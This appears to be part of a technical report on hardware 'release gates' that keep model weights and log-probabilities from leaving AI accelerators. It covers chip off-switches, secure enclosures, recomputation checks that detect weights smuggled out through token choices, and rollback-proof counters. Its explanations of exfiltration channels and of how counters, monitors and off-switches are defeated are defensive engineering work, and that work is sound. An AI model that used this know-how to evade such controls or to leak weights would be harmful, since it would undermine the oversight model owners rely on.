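### Using the network card

Replacing the network card may be the quickest way to add an interlock, because it leaves the accelerator unchanged. Cards such as NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware and carry up to 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s). Petrie and Aarne point to Amazon, which uses its Nitro cards as a hardware boundary between virtual machines and fits its own network cards in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks. Other large cloud companies also have custom network hardware, so replacing their cards would probably be possible but costly.

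A network card would protect the partner's log-probabilities only on the last part of their path. On the H100, the results currently pass through the virtual machine first, where compromised serving software could write them to a disk instead. The card would also miss traffic between GPUs. Jain and colleagues list GPUs that share the connections but take no part in the inference as a possible route to a model's weights. The serving software might also encrypt the results before the card receives them, and the card could then measure their size but not check their format.

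Direct copying from GPU to network card would make this placement more attractive. If the GPU encrypted protected data so that only the card could decrypt it, the virtual machine could no longer read it in transit. This would still require changes to the GPU's firmware, and the GPU and the card would need a reliable way to authenticate each other.

The server's management module would be even easier to replace, but it is not on the main data path. Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker may find its readings easier to falsify. It could keep a second record for comparison but could not hold back a release.

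### The secure enclosure

Someone could defeat any of these processors by removing it or wiring around it. FlexHEG's other main component is therefore a secure enclosure, which could surround a chip, a circuit board or a whole rack. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one uses sensors, such as a conductive mesh in its walls, to detect a breach and react at once. A third kind derives a secret key from the enclosure's physical properties, so damaging the walls destroys the key.

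The right reaction to tampering depends on what the designer wants to prevent. Petrie and Aarne discuss permanently disabling the accelerator with a surge of voltage or a small charge of reactive material, because a country might otherwise remove the controls and keep using the chip. For a release gate, erasing its keys and all protected data could be enough, because a thief would still have a working GPU but not the partner's log-probabilities or the means to forge a release.

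The need for cooling and repairs makes the enclosure hard to build. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls without giving an attacker a way in. Larger enclosures are easier to design, but a single failed part may force someone to open them. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems accounted for 78% of the unexpected ones. Sealing a whole rack would probably require spare accelerators inside it.

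Four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, have the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of these devices, though someone broke an older IBM device. They still think a state could probably compromise the best current enclosures. The cost of compromising each device is hard to estimate, and it matters a lot here because one successful attack is enough to steal an AI model.

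### Off-switches in firmware and in circuits

Two proposals for switching off AI chips differ in whether the check runs in firmware or fixed logic. In the firmware version, the accelerator would need occasional authorisation from its manufacturer or a regulator to keep working. This version would be quicker to deploy because it would use security hardware that the chip already has. But Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, warns that a sophisticated physical attack on a single point could defeat it.

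The embedded version spreads the decision over thousands of small "security blocks". Each block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, who returns a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance. It then subtracts one for each operation and stops a small but essential piece of the chip's logic when the allowance reaches zero. The random number prevents anyone from reusing a licence. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so cutting the power forfeits any unused allowance instead of restoring what the chip has spent.

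Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking the signature. Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Petrie bases this estimate on published circuit sizes, and supports the rest of the case by reviewing possible attacks and defences. The firmware version discussed here is also only a proposal, and neither proposal includes measurements of an off-switch working in an AI accelerator.

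The main security argument for the embedded version is that an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks, without damaging the logic around them, to use a locked chip. This does not apply directly to release enforcement, because an attacker needs only one unguarded exit to steal log-probabilities, even if ten thousand blocks are spread around the rest of the chip. Placing several blocks in series on the same exit would help, because each would have to allow the transfer.

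A single block is still close to what a release gate needs. It accepts signed permission, holds an allowance, subtracts from it and fails closed. Much of the design could carry over if the model owner signed the licences and the block counted outgoing bytes instead of operations. The key storage would have to change, because Petrie's design builds the authoriser's public key permanently into the circuit, and a rented accelerator would have to load a new key for each model owner and lock it until the next reset.

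### Circuits that hold data until a check passes

Either the DMA controller or the memory controller could check reads against a list of protected addresses at full speed, but only the memory controller would check every read, including reads by engines the designer forgot. Both would need to divide memory finely, because a 4,096-byte page could hold top-20 lists for 49 token positions, possibly belonging to several customers.

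Research on smaller devices suggests that finer control is possible. *Tessera* (2026) protects weights in 64-byte pieces and decrypts them as they arrive in an accelerator's on-chip memory. The paper's test on an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer whose processor and accelerator share memory, recovered all the weights of three small models through an ordinary system interface. The test showed that software on the main processor could read the accelerator's data, which had been assumed impossible.

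*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University, offers a closer example of holding results back. It describes a "streaming guard" for accelerators whose external memory an attacker can alter. The guard protects weights, activations and cached attention state, all of which may change after the chip stores them and before it uses them.

The guard reads data in small units, typically of 256 bytes, with check bits hidden in the data itself. It uses a secret key to calculate what those bits should be. The data then passes through three stages:

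1. If a unit's own check passes, the unit waits in a buffer.
2. If enough further checks pass, the accelerator may use the unit in a calculation.
3. If the full authentication succeeds for everything a result depends on, the result may leave the chip.

When authentication fails, the computation has already happened, but the guard discards the pending result before it leaves. This implements R1 in circuits. Forged weights have a nominal chance of about 2⁻¹²² of passing the last stage, assuming the guard locks the key after 64 failures.

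Qi and colleagues wrote the guard in RTL, a hardware description that software can turn into circuits. They simulated it with a small accelerator and estimated its size using ASAP7, a predictive design kit for 7-nanometre chips. In the tampering cases they tested, no altered data led to an output. They did not report results from a manufactured chip.

| Measure | SILK's guard |
|---|---|
| Area of the logic | 25,800 µm² |
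| Area including memory | 48,500 µm², or 25% of the test accelerator |
| Power at 600 MHz | 5.41 mW |
| Extra time to read all the weights of a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 0.41% |
| Extra time in the worst of ten test blocks | 2.4% |

The time figures are for 4 bytes per clock cycle, which is 2.4 GB/s at 600 MHz. Matching the H100's 3 TB/s of memory traffic would take about 1,250 such guards. An exit gate would need only about 53 to match 128 GB/s of PCIe traffic, and at the reported size they would cover about 2.6 mm². This simple multiplication ignores the wiring and coordination between guards, but it suggests that area need not rule out an exit gate.

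SILK checks that the data going into a calculation is authentic, but not whether the partner is allowed to have the result. Qi and colleagues trust the engines on the chip and exclude confidentiality from their goals, so a malicious program using genuine weights would pass the check. Their tests used a 16 KiB output buffer, and the accelerator stalls when the buffer fills. A full logit vector is about 16 times that size, so a release gate should probably lock the candidate in place in protected GPU memory instead of copying it into its own buffer.

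### How long the check would take

If the gate fingerprints the data itself, as Das's Python program does, the delay depends mainly on the size of the release and the speed of the hashing component. The table uses illustrative rates of 100 MB/s for a small control processor running software and 64 GB/s for dedicated circuits. Neither rate was measured on an NVIDIA component.

| Release | Size | At 100 MB/s | At 64 GB/s |
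|---|---|---|---|
| Top-20 lists for one response | 41 kB | 0.4 ms | 0.6 µs |
| One full logit vector | 256 kB | 2.6 ms | 4 µs |
| Full vectors for one response | 128 MB | 1.3 s | 2 ms |
| Full vectors for 100 responses | 12.8 GB | 128 s | 0.2 s |

Suppose a model generates 50 tokens per second for each user, or one every 20 ms. In that time, the slower processor could hash full logit vectors for at most seven users. It could easily hash the top-20 lists that an evaluation partner is more likely to receive. Dedicated circuits would add almost no delay in either case.

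The gate may not need to hash the data before releasing it. If the hardware locked the memory holding the candidate response before the policy check and unlocked it only after the transfer, nobody could swap the data after approval. The firmware would then process only a short description and a signature, whatever the size of the response. The provider might still need a hash for its records, but the firmware could calculate it later.

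### An accelerator that can only run inference

A more drastic approach removes most of the paths by which data can leave the accelerator. The July 2026 security agenda by Gekker and colleagues calls for a secure weight module, which is specialised, tamper-resistant hardware that protects a model's weights against theft or misuse. One way to build it would be to use an accelerator that can only run inference. The accelerator would accept encrypted weights and prompts, return tokens, and have no command for reading its memory or loading a new program.

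This would remove several of the hardest problems on the H100. A compromised server could not submit a program that copied logits into unmarked memory or caused faults in order to send out addresses. The designer could also check a handful of commands instead of 1,588. If the partner were entitled to top-20 lists, the accelerator would need a built-in function that produced and counted them.

Fixed circuits are less flexible. Providers change their models and serving methods often, so a chip that supported only today's methods might soon be unattractive. A programmable chip that accepted only approved programs would stay useful longer, but anyone relying on it would also have to trust the approval process. Even the strictest version would return ordinary text, in which a compromised component could hide data.

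### Recomputing the output

Checks outside the accelerator can address data hidden in model outputs. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, assume that an attacker controls the inference server and tries to smuggle out the weights in the wording of normal answers. Their defence reruns a sample of the answers on a separate, trusted server.

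A language model usually uses a random seed to pick tokens. If the provider records the prompt, the answer and the seed, the second server can work out which token the model should have chosen at each position. It does this in a single pass over the whole exchange, which uses the hardware much more efficiently than generating the answer token by token.

The two servers will not always agree, even when both are honest. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and a change in the order of additions can tip the choice between two close candidates. About 2% of tokens in the experiments were uncertain in this way. An attacker can hide data by choosing among the tokens that the verifier would accept. If *A*ₜ is the set of acceptable tokens at position *t*, an answer can carry at most

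Σₜ log₂|*A*ₜ|

bits. A position with only one acceptable token carries nothing, and a position with two carries one bit.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 real user prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. Their scoring method wrongly gave the highest possible suspicion score to about 0.1% of honest tokens in the Qwen tests, so they also checked whether each token was among the model's few most likely choices. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two tests together left an attacker less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

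Their paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%. If the rate applies to individual tokens, 1% would mean an average of up to five false alarms in a 500-token answer, while 0.01% would mean about one in every 20 such answers. A provider would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic before letting the test block anything.

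If the same 200-fold slowdown applied to leaking the partner's log-probabilities, sending one top-20 list through the token numbers would take about 7,800 tokens instead of 39. The attacker might still find that worthwhile for a few valuable positions, but copying a whole 500-position response would take 3.9 million tokens.

Recomputation depends on trusted logs, an uncompromised second server and a random sample that the attacker cannot predict. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude side channels and unrestricted physical access. Recomputation cannot detect an administrator reading logits directly from host memory, because those logits never pass through the channel that the verifier checks. The method usually detects a leak after it has happened, although a provider could hold each answer until it passed the check. It complements a release gate well because it limits the one path that a gate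 on the chip has to leave open.

### Guarding the building instead of the chip

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a system that would not need new chips. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes the system, which is designed for a treaty between rival states. The data centre's owner must prove to the other party that it is following the rules, without revealing any secrets.

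Optical splitters copy the light on the fibre cables that connect the servers to the outside network. Simple devices called taps hash the copied traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the owner keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to an isolated room inside the facility. There, computers belonging to each side rebuild the messages and repeat the model's work. A verdict is released only if both sets of computers agree.

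Cankaya relies on guards, cameras and inspections to keep anyone from bypassing the taps. He argues that two rival states will not be able to trust a complex chip made by either of them. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a malicious change in the chemical treatment of the silicon without adding any gates. In his design, both sides need to trust only simple optical parts, which they can examine themselves.

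He aims to keep the system's cost below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, ideally below 1%, and to install it within weeks or months. These are design requirements, not results. The paper is a working draft in which he invites corrections, and he leaves open how fully an operator could explain the traffic that leaves a server.

This system fails Das's tests as a release gate because it can show that the partner received a 101st response but cannot take the response back. Detection could still be enough to deter an evaluation partner with a contract and a reputation to protect, but it would do much less against an intruder who expects no consequences. The system's main advantage over every on-chip design is that a provider could start building it without NVIDIA's help.

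### Policy in firmware, denial in circuits

For a provider that wants prevention and can influence the design of future chips, dividing the work seems better than choosing a single placement. Firmware would handle the parts that change: which outputs count as protected, who the partner is, which sampler the owner has approved, and whether the security epoch is current. Fixed circuits would handle four simpler tasks:

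- They block every engine that can send data out from reading protected memory, except through two output buffers.
- They let only valid token numbers, up to a set length, leave through the buffer for ordinary answers.
- They subtract each byte that leaves through the buffer for protected data from an allowance, and stop at zero.
- They increase that allowance only when the model owner has signed the increase.

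The default denial is the most valuable of these because any new way to copy data that a later driver adds starts closed, whereas a list of forbidden paths would miss it. The owner's signature also limits what malicious firmware could do. If the owner has allowed 4.1 MB, enough for 100 responses with top-20 lists, someone who stole NVIDIA's signing key could install firmware that sent the unused part of that allowance to the wrong person. They could not send the 12.8 GB of full logit vectors through the same buffer, although they could still hide data in ordinary tokens.

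However, a flaw in fixed circuits lasts as long as the chip. The memory encryption in existing Intel processors, for example, cannot be patched. A provider that had bought thousands of accelerators with a faulty gate might have to replace them or accept the leak.

The harm from the flaw depends on whether the circuits wrongly refuse or wrongly allow a release. If they wrongly refuse one, the partner loses some log-probabilities, but ordinary answers continue through the other buffer. If they wrongly allow one, the firmware can still refuse it, provided that it runs its own complete check and can always add restrictions but never remove those in the circuits. A firmware update could then turn off the affected engine or reject the kind of request that triggers the flaw. Protection would fall to the level of a gate in firmware alone.

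Running a complete check in both firmware and fixed circuits fails against an attacker who controls the firmware and knows of a flaw in the circuits. Updates cannot help in that case, so the circuits should be small enough to test thoroughly before manufacture. The two checks may also disagree and block legitimate releases. But putting everything in firmware gives an attacker with the signing key full control from the start.

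The case for waiting for the new circuits is weaker when the likely attacker is an administrator at the cloud company. Firmware that really controlled the copy engines would stop that person's software attacks, and a provider could have it years before the first chip with those circuits.

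## Storing a release count that cannot be wound back

A GPU's working memory is erased when the power goes off, so a gate in its firmware must store its count of the partner's responses, 100 so far, somewhere that survives a restart. On a rented server, that storage is usually a disk or memory chip that the cloud operator can access. The gate can encrypt and sign the record to stop the operator from reading or forging the count, but the operator can still replace the current record with one the gate wrote last week.

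### Why encryption and a signature are not enough

Suppose the gate saves a signed record of the count after each release. The operator copies the record when the count is 20, lets the partner continue to 100, restarts the machine and supplies the old copy. The signature is genuine and the record decrypts correctly, but the gate can't detect that it is out of date because the restart erased everything the gate could have compared it with.

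*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same weakness with a bank account managed by a program under Intel's SGX. The account holds 300 and pays 100 to one user and 200 to another. The attacker then restarts the program with the record of the opening balance, and the empty account pays out another 100. This works because the processor keeps no lasting state between runs of the protected program. An attacker can also run two copies of the program at once. If two copies of a gate both loaded a count of 99, each would release response number 100.

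*MammothDP* (2026), a paper on differential privacy, describes a close parallel to a release allowance. Differential privacy adds noise to query results and sets a budget for how much all the results together may reveal about individuals. A protected program checks the budget, runs the query, deducts the amount used, saves an encrypted record and releases the result. If the host then supplies an earlier record, the program uses the same budget again.

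Under Das's rule, no crash, restored virtual machine, replay or pair of simultaneous requests may recreate allowance that a gate has already spent. Das does not prescribe a mechanism. The rule does let a gate lose allowance, and many of the designs below make use of this.

To follow the rule, the gate needs a value that the attacker cannot roll back. Engineers usually use a monotonic counter, which can only increase. The gate writes the counter's value into each record it saves, and after a restart it accepts only a record whose value matches the counter. The counter can be kept in storage that only the gate can write to, or on other machines that act as witnesses by storing the latest value.

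### How the iPhone's passcode counter failed

Apple's iPhone 5c limited how quickly anyone could guess its passcode. After five wrong guesses, it imposed a delay that grew from five seconds to an hour, and the owner could set it to erase its data after ten wrong guesses. It stored the number of failed guesses in an ordinary flash memory chip outside the main processor. When the FBI could not unlock a terrorist suspect's iPhone 5c in early 2016, several experts suggested restoring the flash to an earlier state. The FBI's director, James Comey, told reporters that this did not work.

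In *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, Skorobogatov (2016) wound back an iPhone 5c's count of passcode guesses. He copied the contents of the flash chip, used up six guesses and restored the copy, and the phone allowed six more. Each cycle took about 90 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take about 40 hours. Preparing cloned chips in advance cut the cycle to 45 seconds and the maximum time to about 20 hours. At that rate, a six-digit passcode would take about three months.

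The attack needed possession of the phone, parts costing under $100 and the skill to remove a glued chip without damaging it. Skorobogatov did not have to break the encryption or learn the secret in the main processor on which the phone's keys depended, because the phone itself decrypted whatever he restored. The phone's security also relied on the flash returning what the processor had last written, and that assumption failed.

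Apple's undocumented flash interface slowed him down but did not stop him. His first clone did not start the phone because it lacked some hidden pages, and the clones worked once he found and copied those pages. Flash wear would also have delayed an attack on longer passcodes. Trying every six-digit passcode would take more than 160,000 rewrites if he restored the original chip after every six guesses, and he put the chip's endurance at a few thousand. He avoided that limit by using clones.

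### What Apple's later counter does differently

Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes how later devices store such counts. The Secure Enclave is a security processor inside the main chip, which the iPhone 5c lacked. Older versions kept their protected data in a small memory chip that only the Secure Enclave could access but that had no security features of its own. Starting with the A12 processor, Apple paired the Secure Enclave with a Secure Storage Component, a device with unchangeable code, its own secret key and sensors that detect physical tampering. The two communicate over an encrypted and authenticated link.

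Devices first released in autumn 2020 or later have a second version of this component with "counter lockboxes". A lockbox contains a count, a maximum, a random value and a value for checking the passcode. When someone enters a passcode, the component first raises the count. If the count is over the maximum, the component erases the lockbox. Otherwise it checks the passcode. If the passcode is correct, the component resets the count to zero and returns a secret that the phone needs to decrypt the user's data.

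A release gate could use most of this design. The component raises the count before checking a guess, so someone who cuts the power partway through should lose a guess rather than gain one. It also controls access to the secret, so skipping the count doesn't reveal it. A gate could do the same by keeping the key it needs for protected releases in the storage chip, which would provide the key only after raising the count.

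Unlike Apple's count, a release count must not return to zero after a success, and only a new allowance signed by the model owner should extend it. Apple's count is also 8 bits long, so it stops at 255. That is enough to count the partner's 100 responses but not to count bytes, which are the more robust unit.

### Where a gate could keep its count

| Store | What prevents rollback | Published speed and endurance |
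|---|---|---|
| Fuses in the chip | Each fuse changes once, permanently | One fuse per step if every step burns one |
| Non-volatile memory in the chip | The data never leaves the silicon | Depends on the memory |
| TPM counter | The TPM refuses to lower it | Tens of milliseconds per operation, limited writes |
| Intel SGX counter | Intel's management processor refuses to lower it | 80–250 ms to raise, about 1.05 million writes |
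| Replay-protected flash | The flash chip checks each write against its own counter | Depends on the chip |
| Replicated counter | Other machines remember the latest value | 1–2 ms on a local network, no wear |

Fuses are the hardest of these to reverse, but they run out. A counter that burns one fuse per release needs 100 fuses for the partner and a million for a customer with a million releases. Fuses suit numbers that rarely change, such as the security epoch.

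Storing the count inside the GPU would avoid exposed connections, but the manufacturing processes for the most advanced processors do not usually include flash memory. A lasting count will therefore probably sit in a separate chip, as Apple's does. The connection between the two chips then needs encryption and authentication.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component found in most PCs and servers. *CRISP* (2024) notes that TPM counters are slow and wear out quickly, and *Chimera* (2026) reports that hardware counters in general take tens of milliseconds per operation.

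The best published measurements are of SGX's counters, which Intel stored in the same flash chip as the computer's startup software. Matetic and colleagues measured 80–250 ms to increment a counter and 60–140 ms to read one. Other groups obtained similar results. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) measured an average of 60 ms per increment, and *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reached 13 increments per second.

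The SGX counter's memory became unusable after about 1.05 million writes. A program that raised the counter every 250 ms would reach that limit in three days, and one that raised it every minute would reach it in two years. Matetic and colleagues also found that reinstalling Intel's software or removing the motherboard battery deleted every counter. A missing counter is less dangerous than a rewound one, provided the gate refuses to release anything when it finds no counter. If the gate instead created a new counter at zero, the operator could easily restore the allowance by deleting the old one.

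A provider could not rely on these counters today. According to Intel's support article *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, last reviewed in August 2021, Intel removed them from all Linux platforms starting with version 2.9 of its development kit, and some cloud companies use a TPM for counters instead.

Replay-protected flash combines storage and a counter in a single cheap part. The eMMC standard for embedded flash has included a replay-protected block since version 4.4, but similar protection is optional in the flash chips that hold a PC's firmware. *Hello Again* (2026) tested nine PCs whose TPM runs as firmware and saves its state in such a chip. The researchers changed the state, for example with a failed login, and then restored the older contents. The TPM detected this on seven of the nine machines. They concluded that AMD's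 processors likely have no standalone rollback protection for this state, but cautioned that their sample may not represent all AMD systems. A provider would therefore have to check which flash chip each board maker fitted.

### Using other machines as witnesses

ROTE, the system that Matetic and colleagues built at ETH Zurich, stores each machine's counters on the other machines in its group instead of locally. When a protected program changes its state, it raises its counter and sends the new value to the other machines, which record the value and echo it. The program returns the echoes, and each machine checks them before giving a final acknowledgement. The program accepts and saves the new state only after this step. After a restart, it asks the other machines for the latest value and rejects any saved state with a lower value.

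The number of helpers depends on how many may fail. If an attacker has compromised up to *f* of them and up to *u* are unreachable, the group needs

*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

helpers. An update can't wait for the unreachable ones, so it finishes when *n* − *u* = *f* + *u* + 1 have acknowledged it. A restarted program also hears from at least *f* + *u* + 1. The two sets must share at least

2(*f* + *u* + 1) − *n* = *f* + 1

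helpers, so at least one honest helper both stored the latest value and answers the request. In a server with eight GPUs, each GPU could use the other seven as helpers. The group would then tolerate two compromised GPUs and two unreachable ones, and every update would wait for five acknowledgements.

On a local network, an update took 1–2 ms. Groups spread over distant sites took hundreds of milliseconds, which is no faster than the SGX counter, but unlike that counter, the helpers don't wear out. Matetic and colleagues show that the only way to break the guarantee is to reset every participating machine to its initial state.

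That condition is hard for an outsider to meet but easy for the cloud operator, who owns the building. Eight GPUs in one server share an administrator and a power supply, so a group made up only of them would offer little protection against the operator. *Trust Management as a Service* also describes ROTE's protection as less robust than a hardware counter's. A model owner should keep enough of the witnesses on its own premises that the operator's machines cannot complete an update or a recovery without at least one of them.

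Later systems have developed the idea for cloud services, including *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023), which was designed for confidential computing. *CVM-Store* (2026) reports that confidential virtual machines still have no monotonic counters of their own and must rely on an outside party. Its system saves file changes in batches and registers each batch with that party. The host can return the machine to the previous batch until the new one is registered. A crash loses at most one batch in the safer of the system's two modes and up to two in the faster mode.

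A file system can often tolerate losing its last few changes, but a release gate that sent data before registering the batch would forget those releases after a restart, and the partner could obtain them again. The gate would therefore have to hold every response in a batch until the witness confirmed the new count. The collective-memory system from 2017 has a similar limitation. With batching, it ran between 96 and 2,063 times faster than an imitation of the SGX counter, but its designers acknowledge that a hardware counter detects a rollback immediately. Late detection would be of little use to a release gate because the log-probabilities would already have been sent.

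Update speed matters less for a release count than for the databases these systems usually serve. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token response takes 10 seconds to generate. Waiting 250 ms for a slow hardware counter would add 2.5% to that time, and a 2 ms ROTE update would add 0.02%.

### What happens when the power fails

A well-designed gate handles each release in three steps. It reserves a unit by saving the higher count, releases the data, and finalises the record by marking the reservation complete. The table shows what happens if power fails at each point in the partner's hundredth response.

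| Power fails | Saved record | Data that has left | Safe recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reservation is saved | 99 | None | Start again |
| Between reserving and releasing | 100, incomplete | None | Count the unit as spent |
| During the release | 100, incomplete | Some | Count the unit as spent |
| Between releasing and finalising | 100, incomplete | All | Count the unit as spent |
| After finalising | 100, complete | All | Nothing to do |

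A gate that has just restarted cannot distinguish between the three rows marked "100, incomplete", so it must count every incomplete reservation as used. If it returned the unit in case the partner had received nothing, someone who controlled the power could cut it just after every release and collect the hundredth response again and again. Under this rule, the partner gets at most one release for each unit and occasionally gets none.

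A gate that released first and counted afterwards would never lose allowance in a crash, but it would give the same attacker unlimited responses. Das mentions timeouts, acknowledgements and "poison" states as possible recovery rules. A timeout that automatically restored the unit of allowance would break his rule unless there was proof that no data had left.

The lost responses could be recovered. The gate could encrypt each candidate release with a fresh key and hand the encrypted data to the host before the partner is entitled to it. The write that raises the count to 100 would also save that key. The gate would then send the key to the partner, encrypted so that only the partner could use it. If the power failed then, the gate could safely send the same key again, because it would open only the response already counted. Nobody seems to have tested this on an accelerator, and each write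 would be larger.

Power can also fail during a write and leave the record unreadable. The usual precaution is to alternate between two storage locations, so the previous record stays intact until the new one is complete. If the write for number 100 fails, the gate reads 99, which is correct because the release hadn't started.

Counting for many customers is harder. There may not be enough hardware counters for each to have one. *SvTPM* (2019), for instance, had to work with a total of 256 SGX counters. The gate would then keep a table of all the customers' counts on an ordinary disk and protect the table's version number with a single counter. It now has two things to update, and *Chimera* explains why neither order is safe:

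- If the gate raises the counter first and the power fails before it saves the table, the newest table is one version behind. The gate cannot tell this accident from an attack, so it can't recover.
- If the gate saves the table first, an attacker can interrupt it before the counter moves and make it save several different tables with the same version number.

Suppose the gate saves table 51, which charges customer A, and the attacker cuts the power before the counter reaches 51. After the restart, customer B makes a request. The gate saves another table 51, which charges B, raises the counter to 51 and releases B's data. The attacker then restarts the machine again and supplies the table that charges A. Its number matches the counter, so the gate accepts it, and the unit charged to B is restored.

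Protected storage that can hold a short fingerprint of the current table solves both problems. The gate saves the new table to disk, replaces the fingerprint in one write, and only then releases the data. Exactly one table matches the fingerprint at any time. This is a good reason to prefer such storage over a component that can only count.

### How long the storage would last

Even the partner's 100 releases written one at a time would barely use up any storage. The problem arises when one GPU makes protected releases for many customers. If the memory survives *W* writes, each write covers *B* releases and the GPU makes *r* releases per second, the memory lasts

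*T* = *WB* / *r*

seconds. The table assumes 10 releases per second. The 100,000 writes are an assumption, but a plausible one, since Skorobogatov gives typical limits of tens of thousands of rewrites for one common kind of flash and hundreds of thousands for another. The other limit is the one measured for SGX.

| Writes before failure | Releases per write | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 2.8 hours |
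| 100,000 | 1,000 | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 16,000 | 5 years |
| 1.05 million | 1 | 29 hours |
| 1.05 million | 1,000 | 3.3 years |

The gate covers 1,000 releases with one write by marking the whole block as used in advance and then counting through it in working memory. This follows the rule because a crash can only lose the unused part of the block. Blocks also compensate for slow storage. A counter that takes 250 ms to increment allows only four writes per second, which is too few for 10 releases per second if each release needs its own write.

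The block size should depend on the customer. A block of 1,000 is ten times the partner's entire allowance, so the gate should write each of the partner's releases separately. For a customer allowed a million releases, losing a full block in a crash would waste 0.1% of the allowance. In a planned shutdown, the gate can avoid that loss by saving the number it actually used. This requires storage that accepts a newer record with a smaller number, which rules out a counter that only moves up.

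Working memory also needs protection, because an attacker who could replay its contents could restore an old block while the gate was using it. The simplest protection is to keep the running count in memory inside the processor. Apple's security processor instead uses ordinary external memory. It stores a changing number with each block of data and protects those numbers with a tree of checks whose root stays on the chip. If someone restores an old block, the check fails and the processor stops accepting requests until the next restart.

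An attacker could also wear out the memory deliberately. Forcing 10 writes per second would destroy the assumed memory in under three hours. The gate should limit how often any one customer can cause a write, and it must not release anything protected once the storage has failed.

### Sharing 100 releases among eight GPUs

When eight GPUs serve the partner, their counts must total no more than 100. Das lets a provider divide an allowance into parts that do not overlap. For example, each GPU could receive 12 releases, for a total of 96, while a coordinator keeps the other four.

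This keeps the total at 100 but can leave much of it on GPUs that receive no requests. If the serving software sends all the partner's requests to one GPU, that GPU runs out after 12 responses and can get four more from the coordinator. The partner then receives a refusal after 16 responses, with 84 unused on the other seven GPUs.

The coordinator can move unused releases between GPUs if one GPU's balance is reduced before another's is increased. For example, a GPU with 12 unused releases first saves a new balance of six, then signs a statement that it has given up six. The coordinator then assigns those six elsewhere. If the power fails partway through, the six releases may be lost, but two GPUs cannot both hold them. Each statement needs a unique number so that nobody can reuse it.

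Suppose a GPU fails after releasing two of its 12 responses. If no one can read its record, the coordinator must count all 12 as released. Issuing 12 replacements could then take the partner's total to 112. Advancing the security epoch would prevent the GPU from using its old allowance after repair, but it would not show how many responses the GPU released before it failed. The model owner might reasonably accept 112 for a trusted partner, but it should explicitly sign that increase so that an operator cannot obtain more by repeatedly reporting failed GPUs.

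A planned GPU replacement should lose nothing if the count moves with the work. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) points out that a hardware counter cannot protect a program against rollback if the program moves to another machine and the counter does not. The system it describes transfers the counter's value with the program and terminates the process if the new machine has not loaded the value correctly. For a release count, the old GPU would also have to give up its allowance before the new one started. Carrying the count through a firmware update raises similar problems.

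The coordinator needs the same protection as the gates. If an operator could restore the coordinator's records to a point before the 96 releases, the coordinator would issue them again.

Dividing the allowance seems unnecessary for the evaluation partner. All eight GPUs could query one protected counter before each release, which would add a millisecond or two on a local network, and no unused allowance would be stuck on a single GPU. Divided allowances make more sense for customers with thousands of releases per minute, or for GPUs in distant data centres.

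### Using up someone else's allowance

Any count that never goes back makes a different kind of attack possible, in which someone uses up a partner's allowance to deny them the service. Das lists this among the questions he expects a sceptical reviewer to ask. The attack might come from a colleague with access to the same account, or from compromised serving software that makes requests in the partner's name.

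The gate can stop false requests by requiring the partner to sign each one. The signature should cover a number that the partner never reuses, so that the serving software cannot resubmit an old request. An organisation with several users could divide its allowance among them in advance. The serving software could still discard the encrypted response after the gate has counted it against the allowance, but the partner would notice and could ask for the same response again.

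Crashes can also waste allowance. If each of the eight GPUs reserved its 12 releases as one block and counted through them in working memory, eight well-timed crashes would destroy up to 96 of the partner's 100 releases. Anyone able to crash a GPU they share with the partner could attempt this. Smaller blocks limit the loss but wear out the storage faster because they require more writes. The partner's allowance is small enough that each release can be written to storage individually, which reduces the loss to one release per crash.

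Counters can also run out. *SvTPM* had only 256 SGX counters available, so it added a way for users to destroy old ones. If a gate created a counter for every new account, one customer with many accounts could use up the counters and shut out everyone else, so only the model owner should be able to open an account with an allowance.

### What current GPUs offer

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) say in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on commercial GPUs, and that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log. Because they do not trust these counters, they instead give the GPU computing puzzles and infer how busy it is from its response times.

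Monfared and colleagues make the claim about counters in their introduction without a test or a citation, so it is weak evidence about any particular counter. It probably holds for usage statistics that a driver collects and can clear. It may hold less well for the H100's confidential mode, because a firewall hides most of the GPU's registers from the host. They acknowledge that this mode gives telemetry some protection but does not guarantee an accurate account of the resources used.

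NVIDIA's public documentation describes no persistent counter that a customer's release policy could use and that the host cannot rewind. Nothing published suggests that the H100's identity fuses, or the small memory chip that can hold its confidential-mode setting, could store a customer's count. The rest of the server does not provide such a counter either, because confidential virtual machines also lack one.

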